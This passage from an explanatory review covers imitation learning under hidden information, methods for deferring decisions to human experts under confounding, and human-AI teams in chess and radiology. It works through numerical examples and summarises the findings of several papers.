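In one of the paper's simulations, such a model pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won 5 times, although arm 1 was the best. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that only the effects of those actions count as evidence.

The error is harmless when feedback is strong enough. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a single loss would reduce the probability for arm 3 to 7% even with the mistaken update. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries between strong enough and too weak feedback in a similar game. When feedback was strong enough, the model eventually did as well as the expert. Otherwise, it kept repeating its first choice and was right a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 turns.

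### Letting the expert correct the imitator

Swamy and colleagues compared behavioural cloning, which uses only recordings of the expert, with DAgger, in which the imitator acts and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. DAgger's training data therefore include the imitator's own mistakes and the right responses to them. In the slot-machine game, a learner that treated its own pulls correctly, as this kind of training encourages, matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

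They also tested both methods on a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the imitator could see only whether it was going too fast or too slow. Giving the cloned policy its last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. With DAgger, the same history caused no sharp decline, and the imitator eventually predicted the expert's actions better than without history. The averages come from only four runs.

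DAgger needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to whatever the imitator does. This is easy in a simulator, where the expert can be a program with access to everything in the simulation. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trains a robot this way, and notes that situations the teacher can tell apart may look the same to the robot yet need different actions. In a hospital, a doctor would have to examine the patients, monitor the model's decisions and keep advising it.

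The problem is harder with recordings alone, because they don't show what would have happened if the imitator had opened a different box from the expert. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021. They also applied the argument to language models, which may treat the fact that they have just generated a false statement as evidence that it is true. This applies to a model trained only to continue recorded text. Developers now also train language models on feedback about their own outputs, which should make the error less common.

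*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that an imitator can infer the facts from the history, but the disturbances create misleading patterns. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a gust of wind that affects both a compass and the expert's steering. The imitator learns to turn right when the compass points east, although the compass reading is irrelevant to where it should go. According to the 2025 paper, if a disturbance can persist through the whole episode, its effects cannot be separated from what the expert meant to do using the recordings alone.

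An imitator that has learned to infer a hidden fact can also fail after a shift. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) considers experts who respond to an unrecorded condition when the imitator has only noisy measurements of it. If a hospital changes how it takes those measurements, the imitator's inferences may become wrong even if the doctors reason as before. For example, a model that had learned to predict from troponin results when doctors suspect a heart attack would have this problem after the laboratory switched to a different troponin test.

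## How can a policy be learned when hidden information shaped past decisions?

A system that learns from how experts' decisions turned out, instead of only imitating them, may do better than the experts did. But the outcomes can mislead it if the experts relied on something nobody recorded, a problem the earlier shop example assumed was absent. An unrecorded fact that influenced both a decision and its outcome is called a hidden confounder. A private feature becomes one if the expert acts on it and it also affects the outcome. The more experts have relied on useful private information, the less one can trust a simple reading of their records.

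### How good decisions mislead

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give a small example. Picture it as 1,000 patients with identical records, half of whom have a hidden fact U = 1 and half U = 0. A doctor chooses between two actions with these losses (lower is better, so −2 is the best result):

| | U = 1 | U = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Action 0 | 0 | −1 |

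The doctor has some idea of U and picks the better action 80% of the time, for an average loss of

0.5 × 0.8 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1) = −1.2

Someone who has the records but not U would compare the average loss for each action. Of the 500 patients who got action 1, 400 had U = 1, so their average loss is −1.6. Of the 500 who got action 0, 400 had U = 0, so their average loss is −0.8. (The paper's formula gives −0.2 for action 0, apparently because of a sign error, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Action 1 looks better than both action 0 and the doctor's decisions, so the obvious policy is to give everyone action 1.

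That policy would score −2 on half the patients and 0 on the rest, an average of −1. The hospital would expect to improve from −1.2 to −1.6 but would instead worsen to −1. Action 1 looked good because the doctor mostly gave it to patients it suited. More records would not correct this. The inverse propensity weighting described earlier would not either, because half of these patients got each action, so every patient gets the same weight.

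### Limiting what the hidden fact could have done

Without any assumption about U, the records say little about what action 1 would do for the patients who didn't get it. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, assumes a limit on how far hidden facts could have moved the decisions:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given x and U) / (odds of the action given x) ≤ Γ

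If Γ = 1, hidden facts had no influence. In the example, the odds of action 1 given the record are 1 to 1. Given U, they are 4 to 1 or 1 to 4, so the true Γ is 4.

Bounds on the outcomes follow from the weights. If Γ is 4, the doctor's probability of choosing action 1 for any one of these patients was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The right weight for a patient who got it, one divided by that probability, is therefore between 1.25 and 5. To find the worst case for action 1, give the 400 good results the lowest weight and the 100 bad ones the highest:

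(400 × 1.25 × (−2) + 100 × 5 × 0) / (400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5) = −1

Swapping the weights gives a best case of −1.88. The weights of the 500 patients should also add up to 1,000, because these patients stand in for everyone. Adding this requirement raises the best case to −1.75.

| | Average in the records | Bounds if Γ = 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 for everyone | −1.6 | −1.75 to −1 | −1 |
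| Action 0 for everyone | −0.8 | −0.875 to −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave it to the doctor | −1.2 | None needed | −1.2 |

The true values lie at the edge of the bounds because this doctor uses U as strongly as Γ allows. The doctor's own result needs no bounds, since the records show what happened when the doctor decided. Deferral is therefore the only option whose estimated value hidden confounding does not affect, as long as the same doctor keeps deciding about similar patients in the same way.

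### Choosing the bound

Someone has to choose Γ, because it can't be determined from the records. The same 1,000 records could have come from a doctor who chose each action by coin toss, if action 1 earned −2 for a random 80% of all patients. Γ would then be 1, and giving everyone action 1 really would earn −1.6 on average.

Gao and Yin suggest setting the bound from knowledge of the field or an estimate from data. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, write that analysts typically calibrate it against confounders they can observe. For example, they might leave the patient's age out of the record, see how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment, and assume that hidden facts matter no more than age. This is a reasonable starting point, but a hidden fact could matter more than any recorded one.

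If the bound is too low, the system relies too heavily on the records. With Γ = 2, the worst case for action 1 in the example is −1.33, which still looks better than the doctor's −1.2. A system using that figure would give everyone action 1 and get −1, which is worse than the doctor's result.

If the bound Γ is set too high, the system defers too much. Suppose the doctor were right only 60% of the time and so scored −0.9. The true Γ would be 1.5, and giving everyone action 1 would be better, at −1. Someone who set Γ to 3 would calculate a worst case of −0.67 for action 1, which is worse than the doctor's −0.9, and would leave the patients to the doctor.

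Ghoummaid and Shalit also suggest choosing the bound so that the share of cases deferred is one the staff can handle. That may be practical, but a bound chosen to fit staff capacity isn't evidence of how strong the confounding is, and any guarantee that depends on a correct bound no longer applies.

### Three rules for deferring

Three recent methods all start from the marginal sensitivity model and data on past cases with the record, the action and the outcome. They differ in how they decide when to defer.

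Gao and Yin's method trains a policy and a router by repeatedly finding the weights within the bounds that make the current system look worst, then adjusting both to do better under those weights. The system can be compared with the expert or with a baseline policy, such as never treating anyone. If it does better even in the worst case, it is better in fact, given enough data and a true Γ no larger than the assumed one. In the example, action 1 might earn only −1 and the doctor earns −1.2, so the system defers. A second version gives each expert a separate Γ and chooses among the experts, which requires records of who made each decision.

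Ghoummaid and Shalit's method, called CARED, turns the bounds into costs. It then trains a classifier with "defer" as an extra answer, as Mozannar and Sontag did for ordinary predictions. Counting gains instead of losses, the costs are

cost of an action = (highest average gain of the other action) − (lowest average gain of this one)

cost of deferring = (lowest average gain of the action the expert didn't take) − (gain the expert got)

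In the example, the cost is 0.875 − 1 = −0.125 for action 1, 1.25 for action 0 and −0.45 on average for deferring, so CARED defers. This is the "conservative" version. An "optimistic" version uses the highest average gain to calculate the cost of deferring. This raises that cost to 0.11, so CARED gives everyone action 1.

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that the choice with the lowest cost is at least as good as the expert's, but only for patients whose own outcomes lie within the bounds. This condition is hard to meet because the bounds are for averages. In the example, action 1 brings each patient a loss of −2 or 0, while the bounds run from −1.75 to −1. No patient satisfies the condition, and the optimistic version does worse than the doctor.

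Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, propose a method called CTLD, which defers according to how much the two actions' bounds overlap:

target probability of deferring = (length of the overlap) / (total length the two ranges cover)

If one action would earn between 5 and 15 and the other between 8 and 18, the ranges overlap by 7 and together span 13, so the target is 7/13, or 54%. CTLD also calculates a target probability for each action from the midpoints of the ranges, and trains a network to reproduce all these targets. Li and colleagues criticise CARED for relying on individual outcomes, which are noisy. If the expert chose the second action in two cases with the same record, the cost of deferring would be −12 for the case with a lucky outcome of 17 and −4 for the case with an outcome of 9.

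But that noise averages out over many cases, and the average outcome shows how good the expert is. CTLD's rule never compares the expert's results with those of the actions. In the example, the two ranges don't overlap, so CTLD never defers, and gets −1 where the doctor would get −1.2. Even when action 1 is certainly the better single action for everyone, someone who can tell the patients apart can still do better. CTLD's guarantee doesn't help here, because it limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the policy its targets define, not the expert.

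Now suppose the doctor reads the hidden fact backwards and picks the better action only 20% of the time. The doctor's average loss is then −0.3, and action 1 for everyone would still earn −1. The table shows what each rule would do with unlimited data and the correct Γ of 4:

| Method | Doctor right 80% of the time | Doctor right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Yin, compared with the doctor | Defers: −1.2 | Defers: −0.3 |
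| CARED, conservative | Defers: −1.2 | Defers: −0.3 |
| CARED, optimistic | Action 1: −1 | Action 1: −1 |
| CTLD | Action 1: −1 | Action 1: −1 |
| Better of deferring and action 1 | −1.2 | −1 |

None of them chooses correctly for both doctors. With the bad doctor, the bounds for action 1 run from −1 to −0.25. Both doctors' results therefore lie within the bounds for action 1, and the records aren't enough to determine which option is better. A cautious rule defers to the doctor, and a bolder one takes action 1. CTLD's target probability of deferring is 0% for the good doctor and 29% for the bad one, when it should be higher for the good doctor.

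### What the experiments found

All three papers use a simulation that Gao and Yin adapted from earlier work. The simulated expert knows which of two actions is better for each case, and this knowledge multiplies the odds of choosing that action by about 12. When the recorded information alone would make the two actions equally likely, the expert picks the better one 92% of the time. The researchers tested each method with values of Γ from about 1 to 55 to see how much a wrong bound mattered.

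Gao and Yin's system beat the expert for a range of Γ around the true value. A similar cautious policy that could not defer almost never beat the expert. Ghoummaid and Shalit repeated the test and found that CARED beat the expert at every Γ, while Gao and Yin's method often did worse than the expert when Γ was wrong. Li and colleagues repeated it again and report that CTLD was stable across the whole range, while CARED deteriorated significantly when Γ was far from the true value. The two later papers disagree about CARED, although they meant to run the same test. Each paper also found its own method best, so the ranking is far from settled.

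A second test used records from a trial of child care and home visits for premature babies, with simulated outcomes and one recorded feature hidden. Ghoummaid and Shalit added a simulated expert who always chose correctly if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases to the expert, so it seems to have learned where this expert was strong. In Li and colleagues' version of the test, CTLD earned more reward than nearly all the other learned policies while deferring less than a third as often as CARED.

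Gao and Yin also tested the method on real data from credit applications and stroke patients, again with simulated decision-makers. Two of the decision-makers made almost no use of hidden information (Γ of about 1.1), and the third made some (about 2.7). The method worked best with the correct bound for each. With all three bounds set to 2.7, the gain was smaller, but the learned policy still did better than never treating anyone.

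The only real human decisions in these tests came from five annotators of biomedical sentences, whose labels Gao and colleagues had used before. The annotators had no information missing from the records, so Gao and Yin created confounding by deleting the 20% of records with the highest losses for one action and the 20% with the lowest losses for the other. Their method did best over a wide range of Γ, which shows that it can cope with records distorted in this way. But no test involved a real expert who knew something the record lacked. In the simulations, the researchers supplied that knowledge and chose its strength to fit the marginal sensitivity model.

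Ghoummaid and Shalit point out that their method assumes experts will treat deferred cases as they did before the system arrived, which may not be true in a hospital. The method also can't evaluate a new expert, since nobody knows what that person would have done in the old cases.

### Using the expert's intention

A doctor who is right 20% of the time knows as much about U as one who is right 80% of the time. The best way to use the first doctor is to ask what they intend to do and do the opposite, which earns −1.2. None of the three deferral methods can do this, because they either follow the doctor's decision or choose an action without using it.

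The remedy is to treat the intended action, what the expert would do if left to decide alone, as one more input. If a' is the intended action, the policy chooses the action a with the lowest

E[loss of a | x, expert intends a']

Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call the result a super-policy and prove that it is at least as good as both the expert and the best policy based on x alone, because it can always follow the intention or ignore it.

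They also give an example in which a recorded feature shows when to follow the expert and when not to. The expert knows a hidden fact and always acts on it in the same way, which is right for one kind of case and wrong for the other. The expert earns an average reward of 0.6, and the best policy without the expert earns 0.4. The super-policy follows the expert on the first kind of case, reverses the expert's decision on the second, and earns 1.0.

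Wang and colleagues say that, with two actions, a super-policy beats both the expert and the best policy based on x only if reversing the expert's choice is best for some kind of case. That is true among cases with identical records, as with the yes-or-no reports discussed earlier. But across cases with different records, a super-policy also beats both if following the expert is best for some kinds of case and overruling them is best for others, which is probably much more common.

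Few professionals are wrong 80% of the time, but they can do worse than random choice, as some bail judges did.

### Why old records are not enough

To learn when to reverse a decision, a system needs to know what happens when it does. Past records never show this, because the action taken was always the one the expert intended. For the bad doctor, the average losses are:

| | Patient gets action 1 | Patient gets action 0 |
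|---|---|---|
| Doctor intends action 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Doctor intends action 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The records contain only −0.4 and −0.2. An ordinary randomised trial, which assigns actions by coin toss without recording intentions, gives only the average of each column, −1 and −0.5, and these averages would favour action 1 for everyone. Filling in all four cells requires recording the intention before tossing the coin.

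*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a casino that has two slot machines. Which machine a player is drawn to depends on whether the player is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino sets the odds so that this machine always pays less than the other. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. Inspectors who send players to a machine at random find that both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. The machines look equally good in both sets of data, yet players who always chose the machine they were not drawn to would win 45% of the time.

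Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best. Without the player's intention, it fell about 150 wins short of the best possible result, no better than choosing at random. When it took the intention into account, it fell 11 short. A version that also started with data on how players fare when they follow their inclination fell only 1 short, because it just had to learn what happens when they go against it.

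With two actions, old records and an ordinary trial are enough between them. The trial shows that action 0 earns −0.5 on average over all patients, and the records show that it earns −0.2 for the half whom the doctor meant to give it. If v is its average loss for the other half, then

0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × v = −0.5

so v is −0.8. The trial's patients have to be like those in the records, and the doctor has to have decided about them in the same way. With three or more actions, the equation has more than one unknown, so one needs the recorded intentions or further assumptions.

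Randomising after the expert has chosen is easy with slot machines. In a hospital, it means a doctor names a treatment and some patients then get a different one at random. An ethics committee might accept this when there is doubt about which treatment is better, but probably not when the doctor is sure.

### Learning from traces of the hidden fact

If nobody can run such an experiment, other recorded facts may contain information about U. Wang and colleagues use two such facts, called proxies. The action proxy, Z, is related to U but gives no further information about the outcome once U, the record and the action are known. The reward proxy, W, is also related to U, but the action must not affect it. Their example is deep brain stimulation, where patients can switch the device on and off according to how they feel. Older medical records might serve as Z, and anxiety ratings from before the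 treatment as W.

For example, suppose that among the bad doctor's patients, Z and W are each 1 for 60% of those with U = 1 and for 40% of those with U = 0. We want to know how the patients who got action 1 would have fared under action 0.

1. Take the patients who got action 0 and split them by Z. Where Z = 1, the average loss is −1/7, and 4/7 of the patients have W = 1. Where Z = 0, the average loss is −3/11, and 6/11 have W = 1.
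2. Find a score for W = 1 and another for W = 0 that reproduce both averages. The only solution is 2 and −3, since (4/7) × 2 + (3/7) × (−3) = −1/7 and (6/11) × 2 + (5/11) × (−3) = −3/11.
3. Apply the scores to the patients who got action 1. Of these, 44% have W = 1, so the estimate is 0.44 × 2 + 0.56 × (−3) = −0.8.

This answer is correct, although none of these patients got action 0 and nobody observed U. The scores work because they turn W into a stand-in for U that is right on average for any mix of patients.

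The calculation is fragile when the proxies are weak. The two groups in step 1 differ by less than three percentage points in how often W is 1. If chance raised that share by one point in the group with Z = 0, the estimate would fall from −0.8 to −1.2, which is below the lowest possible value of action 0 for any patient.

Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with proxies of the same strength, 5,000 cases and an expert who was right 10% of the time. Policies that did not use the expert's intention fell 0.24 to 0.25 short of a policy given the hidden fact. The policy that used it fell 0.17 short. Perfect use of the intention would have reduced the shortfall to 0.05, so even with 5,000 cases the method captured less than half of the possible gain.

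They also applied the method to 13,011 deteriorating patients whom doctors in 48 British hospitals had assessed for intensive care in 2010 and 2011. They aimed to maximise survival over seven days. The policy that used the doctor's recommendation had an estimated survival rate of 88.7%, compared with 88.2% and 88.1% for two policies that ignored it. The difference is small, and it is uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.3 points.

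No patient was treated under any of these policies. The estimates come from the same kind of proxy calculation that produced the policies, so they are right only if the proxies are valid. Z was an early warning score based on the patient's vital signs. W was whether the patient was close to cardiac arrest, which a doctor would surely consider directly when deciding on intensive care. The method doesn't allow that direct link unless W is counted as part of the hidden fact itself.

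### What it costs to keep asking

A policy that uses intentions needs the expert to form one in every case, so it may not relieve a doctor of any cases, whereas deferral can relieve them of most. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, and gives a planning method for a system that may ask for human input only a limited number of times. In the example, asking either doctor lowers the average loss from −1 to −1.2, so asking is worthwhile only if a consultation adds less than 0.2 to the loss.

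The expert may also change. Doctors who know that a system will reinterpret their answers may answer differently or stop thinking hard about them. If the bad doctor learned from their mistakes and became right 80% of the time, a system that still reversed every decision would turn −1.2 into −0.3. To notice this, the hospital would have to keep recording the doctor's intentions and occasionally let the doctor's decision stand.

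## Can a learned manager tell which partner to trust in a long task?

The methods so far treat each case as separate. In a long task, each decision creates the situation for the next one, which a different partner may make. An action that is good if the same partner continues can therefore be bad if the other takes over.

Suppose a chess team can choose between a sharp attack and a quiet move. If the strong partner plays the rest of the game, the attack wins 90% of the time and the quiet move 70%. If the weak partner does, the attack wins 30% and the quiet move 60%. If the strong partner will take over with probability q, the attack is better only when

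0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.7q + 0.6(1 − q)

which means q has to be above 0.6.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with pairs of chess programs. Before each move, a coin toss decided whether a team's strong or weak program would play it, and the two could not consult. One team's strong program was Leela, which plays far better than any person. The other team's strong program chose the move with the best average prospects, taking into account who might move next. In ordinary chess, this second program scored only 14% against Leela, counting draws as half a win, but its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team.

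Its moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering the probability of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points compared with 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. Part of that gap came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team.

The weak partners were versions of Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of human players at a given level. When the researchers replaced them with a very different program of about the same strength, the strong programs designed to partner with Maia lost. A good partner must therefore account for its teammate's style of play as well as its strength.

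### Human-computer teams in chess

The former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced chess between human-computer teams in 1998. From 2005 to 2008, a series of eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed players almost any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs with three computers won the first, beating a grandmaster's team 2.5–1.5 in the final. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) credits the amateurs' skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions, and concludes that a good process can matter more than a strong player.

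ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008) reports that people with machines were considerably stronger than machines alone in the first six tournaments. The comparison was not controlled, because teams used different hardware. In the sixth tournament, a 32-processor computer playing alone won the qualifying stage, then came sixth in the final. The organisers banned fully automatic play from the seventh tournament onwards, so the last two provide little evidence about whether people still helped.

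*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* later used a stronger engine to judge the moves in 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Whether the freestyle teams played better depends on the measure. They produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's choice, but their average error was slightly higher than the computers'.

*“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) says that the human's usual job in centaur chess was to decide which program to follow when programs disagreed. It describes a newer system that uses a program to choose among up to ten others and plays better than the strongest of them alone.

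Human chess ideas have also become less useful. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating opponents who had computers by finding plans that engines of the time missed. In one game, the engines preferred a drawn endgame with an extra pawn, and Edwards found a different endgame that won. After neural-network engines arrived, Edwards won the world correspondence title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. People therefore have little room to improve on the engines, at least in games that start from the normal position.

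### Maia, Leela and a manager

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, separated proposing moves from choosing between them. The chess team paired a Maia network, which imitates strong amateurs, with a Leela network, which learned only by playing itself. Neither searched ahead, and the researchers picked a Leela network weak enough to be about as good as Maia. The team played any move that both networks proposed, and a manager chose when they disagreed.

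The learned manager is a neural network that sees the position but not the two proposed moves. It has to learn which kinds of position suit each partner. The training works as follows:

1. Let the team play games under the current manager, and record every position where Maia and Leela disagree.
2. From each of these positions, play the game out once after Maia's move and once after Leela's. The current manager makes all the later choices in both.
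3. Train a new manager to favour the partner whose move led to the better result.
4. Repeat with the new manager.

The repetition is necessary because a move's value depends on who makes the later moves. A move that leads to an endgame Maia plays well is worth more once the manager has learned to rely on Maia in such endgames.

The researchers compared this manager with a chess expert, which was the engine Stockfish 14, not a person. It saw both proposed moves and chose the one it rated higher. They also built an approximate oracle, which played out the game after each move, using the better partner and the opponent's actual program, and then chose whichever move had led to the better result. Each team played 1,000 games against an older version of Stockfish. The score is the share of games won, with draws counting as half:

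| Who plays or chooses | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team, expert looking one move ahead | 0.4775 |
| Team, best result with a deeper-searching expert | 0.501 |
| Team, learned manager | 0.5435 |
| Team, approximate oracle | 0.799 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so variety alone didn't help. The expert and the learned manager both achieved complementarity, meaning their teams beat either partner alone. The learned manager also beat the expert by a statistically significant margin.

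The learned manager's strategy is harder to describe. Its attention was higher on pieces under attack than on other pieces, so it had learned something about chess, but it was no higher on the moves Maia or Leela would propose. It chose Maia slightly more often later in the game and when the team was ahead. A deep network given only a list of features like these scored 0.47 as manager, and a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same partner. A short list of rules therefore probably couldn't replace the learned manager.

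### Why a stronger expert hardly helps

The expert at its deepest setting would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, but as a manager it never scored above 0.501. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the expert could only choose between two moves, and both might be bad. But the learned manager did better under the same restriction.

Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert overestimates its team because it rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela will propose all the later moves. In the example at the start of this section, such an expert would choose the attack because it wins 90% of the time with strong play, even if the partners would win with it only 30% of the time. Searching deeper wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the estimate for strong play more accurate.

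This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the learned manager had also trained with these two partners against this opponent, while the expert had no such practice. A further test could separate the two explanations by letting the expert play out each proposal with Maia and Leela making the later moves, but without access to the opponent's program.

The oracle's 0.799 also needs some care. The paper treats it as a sign of how much the partners could gain from each other, but the oracle knew how the opponent would reply. If two moves would each win half the time, independently of each other, someone who could see both results before choosing would win

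1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the time, even if the two partners had exactly the same strengths. Some of the oracle's lead is therefore probably foresight that no manager could learn from the position.

### When one partner is much stronger

The researchers then paired the same Maia with three increasingly strong Leela networks, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone still scored about 0.5. With the weakest of the three, the learned manager still beat Leela alone, but by less than the expert did. With the two strongest, neither manager improved on Leela. The oracle still made large gains with all three, although it rarely chose Maia.

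Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a shortage of examples. As Leela improves, Maia's move is better in fewer positions, so the manager has fewer examples to learn from and more chances to choose Maia by mistake. Even a low rate of mistakes in the many ordinary positions can cancel the gains from the few good choices, as can also happen when experts overrule an algorithm because of rare facts.

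Organisations that pair people with strong AI systems could have the same problem. The person may still contribute something valuable, but the system would need a lot of data to learn when. How much these organisations could gain in practice is uncertain, because the evidence that large gains remain comes from the oracle.

### What a simulated human leaves out

The experiment shows that a manager can learn to combine two partners with different strengths. It doesn't test either advantage that human experts may have.

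Maia gets the same board position as Leela, so it has no private features, meaning information that Leela lacks. Chess has hardly any private features, since both players can see everything that matters except each other's plans. Whatever Maia adds must come from interpreting the same position differently. A similar network trained to imitate doctors would also lack the doctors' private features.

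Maia is also a poor test of how people cope with unfamiliar positions. It learned from human games, and playing alongside Leela can lead it into positions that people rarely reach. A person can stop and work out such a position, but Maia picks a move without looking ahead and may fail where a person would not. Similarly, Go amateurs can handle positions that superhuman programs misjudge, but a network trained to copy amateurs' ordinary games might have had no such positions in its training data.

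Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether Maia still played like a human in the team's games. It made more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela, as one would expect from a person, but didn't show the human tendency to avoid moving pieces backwards. These averages over 10,000 disagreements show that Maia kept much of its human style, but not that it would find the same move as a person in a strange position. People also tire, and can get used to a partner over several games, while Maia's network stays fixed.

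### An experiment with real players

To test the two advantages, researchers would need to switch each on and off while keeping everything else the same. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simpler advantage, starting closer to the target. A language model and a person each had a marker in a maze, and the team won when either reached the target. On each turn, the model moved its own marker or gave the move to the person. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games when the person started closer, and never when they did not. A much weaker model, which could solve only 22% of mazes alone, was not selective in this way.

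The four participants were all co-authors of the paper. The model could also see the whole maze, including who was closer, while the person saw only the area around their own marker. A test of private features must instead give the person information the model can't see.

In chess, the researchers could tell the person a useful fact about the opponent, such as that it plays rook endgames badly, and keep this from the engine and the manager. A coin toss would decide which games came with the tip. The value of the private feature to the team would be

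(average score with the tip) − (average score without it)

If the tip improved the person's results when playing alone but not the team's, the manager would be failing to use it.

To test whether the person has an advantage when the data change, half of the games could start from positions that are rare both in human games and in the engine's training. The researchers should choose these positions by a rule set in advance, not by looking for the engine's mistakes. The person and the engine would each play from them alone as well as in the team. A Maia network tuned to that person's past games could also take the person's place. If the person handled the rare positions well and the network didn't, the difference would show how much of the person's skill a simulated human leaves out.

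Such a study would need many games. The learned manager beat the best expert by 0.0425. If results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.4, the study would need about 1,400 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. It would need about 250 to detect a difference of 0.1. Both figures would be higher if the same few people played all the games.

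Training the manager would be even harder, because a person can't replay a position without remembering the first attempt. Researchers could first train the manager with Maia, a chess engine that imitates human play, in the person's place. In games with real people, whenever the partners disagree, researchers could record both proposed moves, choose one at random so that hidden confounding can't bias the comparison, and continue the game from there.

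The manager would also need more input than the board. Like a router given only x, Shoresh and Loewenstein's manager couldn't distinguish the games that came with the tip. If it were also given the person's proposed move, it could detect when that move differed from the tuned Maia network's prediction. The difference might come from the tip or from a blunder, and the manager would have to learn which is more likely from the results of earlier games. For the strange positions, it would need some measure of how unfamiliar each one is, and results from similar positions.

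The manager would also have to remember which partner it had trusted. Suppose the person knows that the opponent plays rook endgames badly and proposes trading queens to reach one. The manager agrees, but on the next move the engine proposes trading the rooks too. Unless the manager follows the person again, the team will have traded queens without getting the rook endgame.

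## Do people use their advantage when they work with an algorithm?

In the chess teams, a separate manager chose between the partners. In most workplaces, the person working with the algorithm also makes that choice. They form a view of the case, see the algorithm's advice and make the final decision, so knowing something the algorithm doesn't will help only if they can tell when it matters.

Early experiments suggested that people often can't use their advantage. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse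 than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One group of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

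| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who can barely recognise a fake review also can't tell when the AI's advice about it is wrong. This is plausible, but the analysis didn't test it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

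These results are out of date because the AI systems are from mid-2023 or earlier. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, more combinations of people and AI will now do worse than the AI alone. The analysis also didn't separate experiments by whether people had information the AI lacked or whether the data had changed, so we can't tell from it how well people use either advantage.

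### Private information and an algorithm's advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied whether radiologists had information that the AI lacked. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, had learned only from X-rays.

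Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the reference diagnosis. The AI's predictions brought them no closer on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. The predictions helped when the AI gave a disease a very low probability. They made the radiologists less accurate when the AI gave an intermediate probability, or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the patient was healthy.

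Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's report would rank a patient with the disease above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. But the radiologists did not achieve this themselves, and having the clinical history made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped them.

The value of the history is a little uncertain because the reference diagnosis was the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, who had also read the history. Some of the 4.0% may reflect agreement with those specialists rather than better diagnosis.

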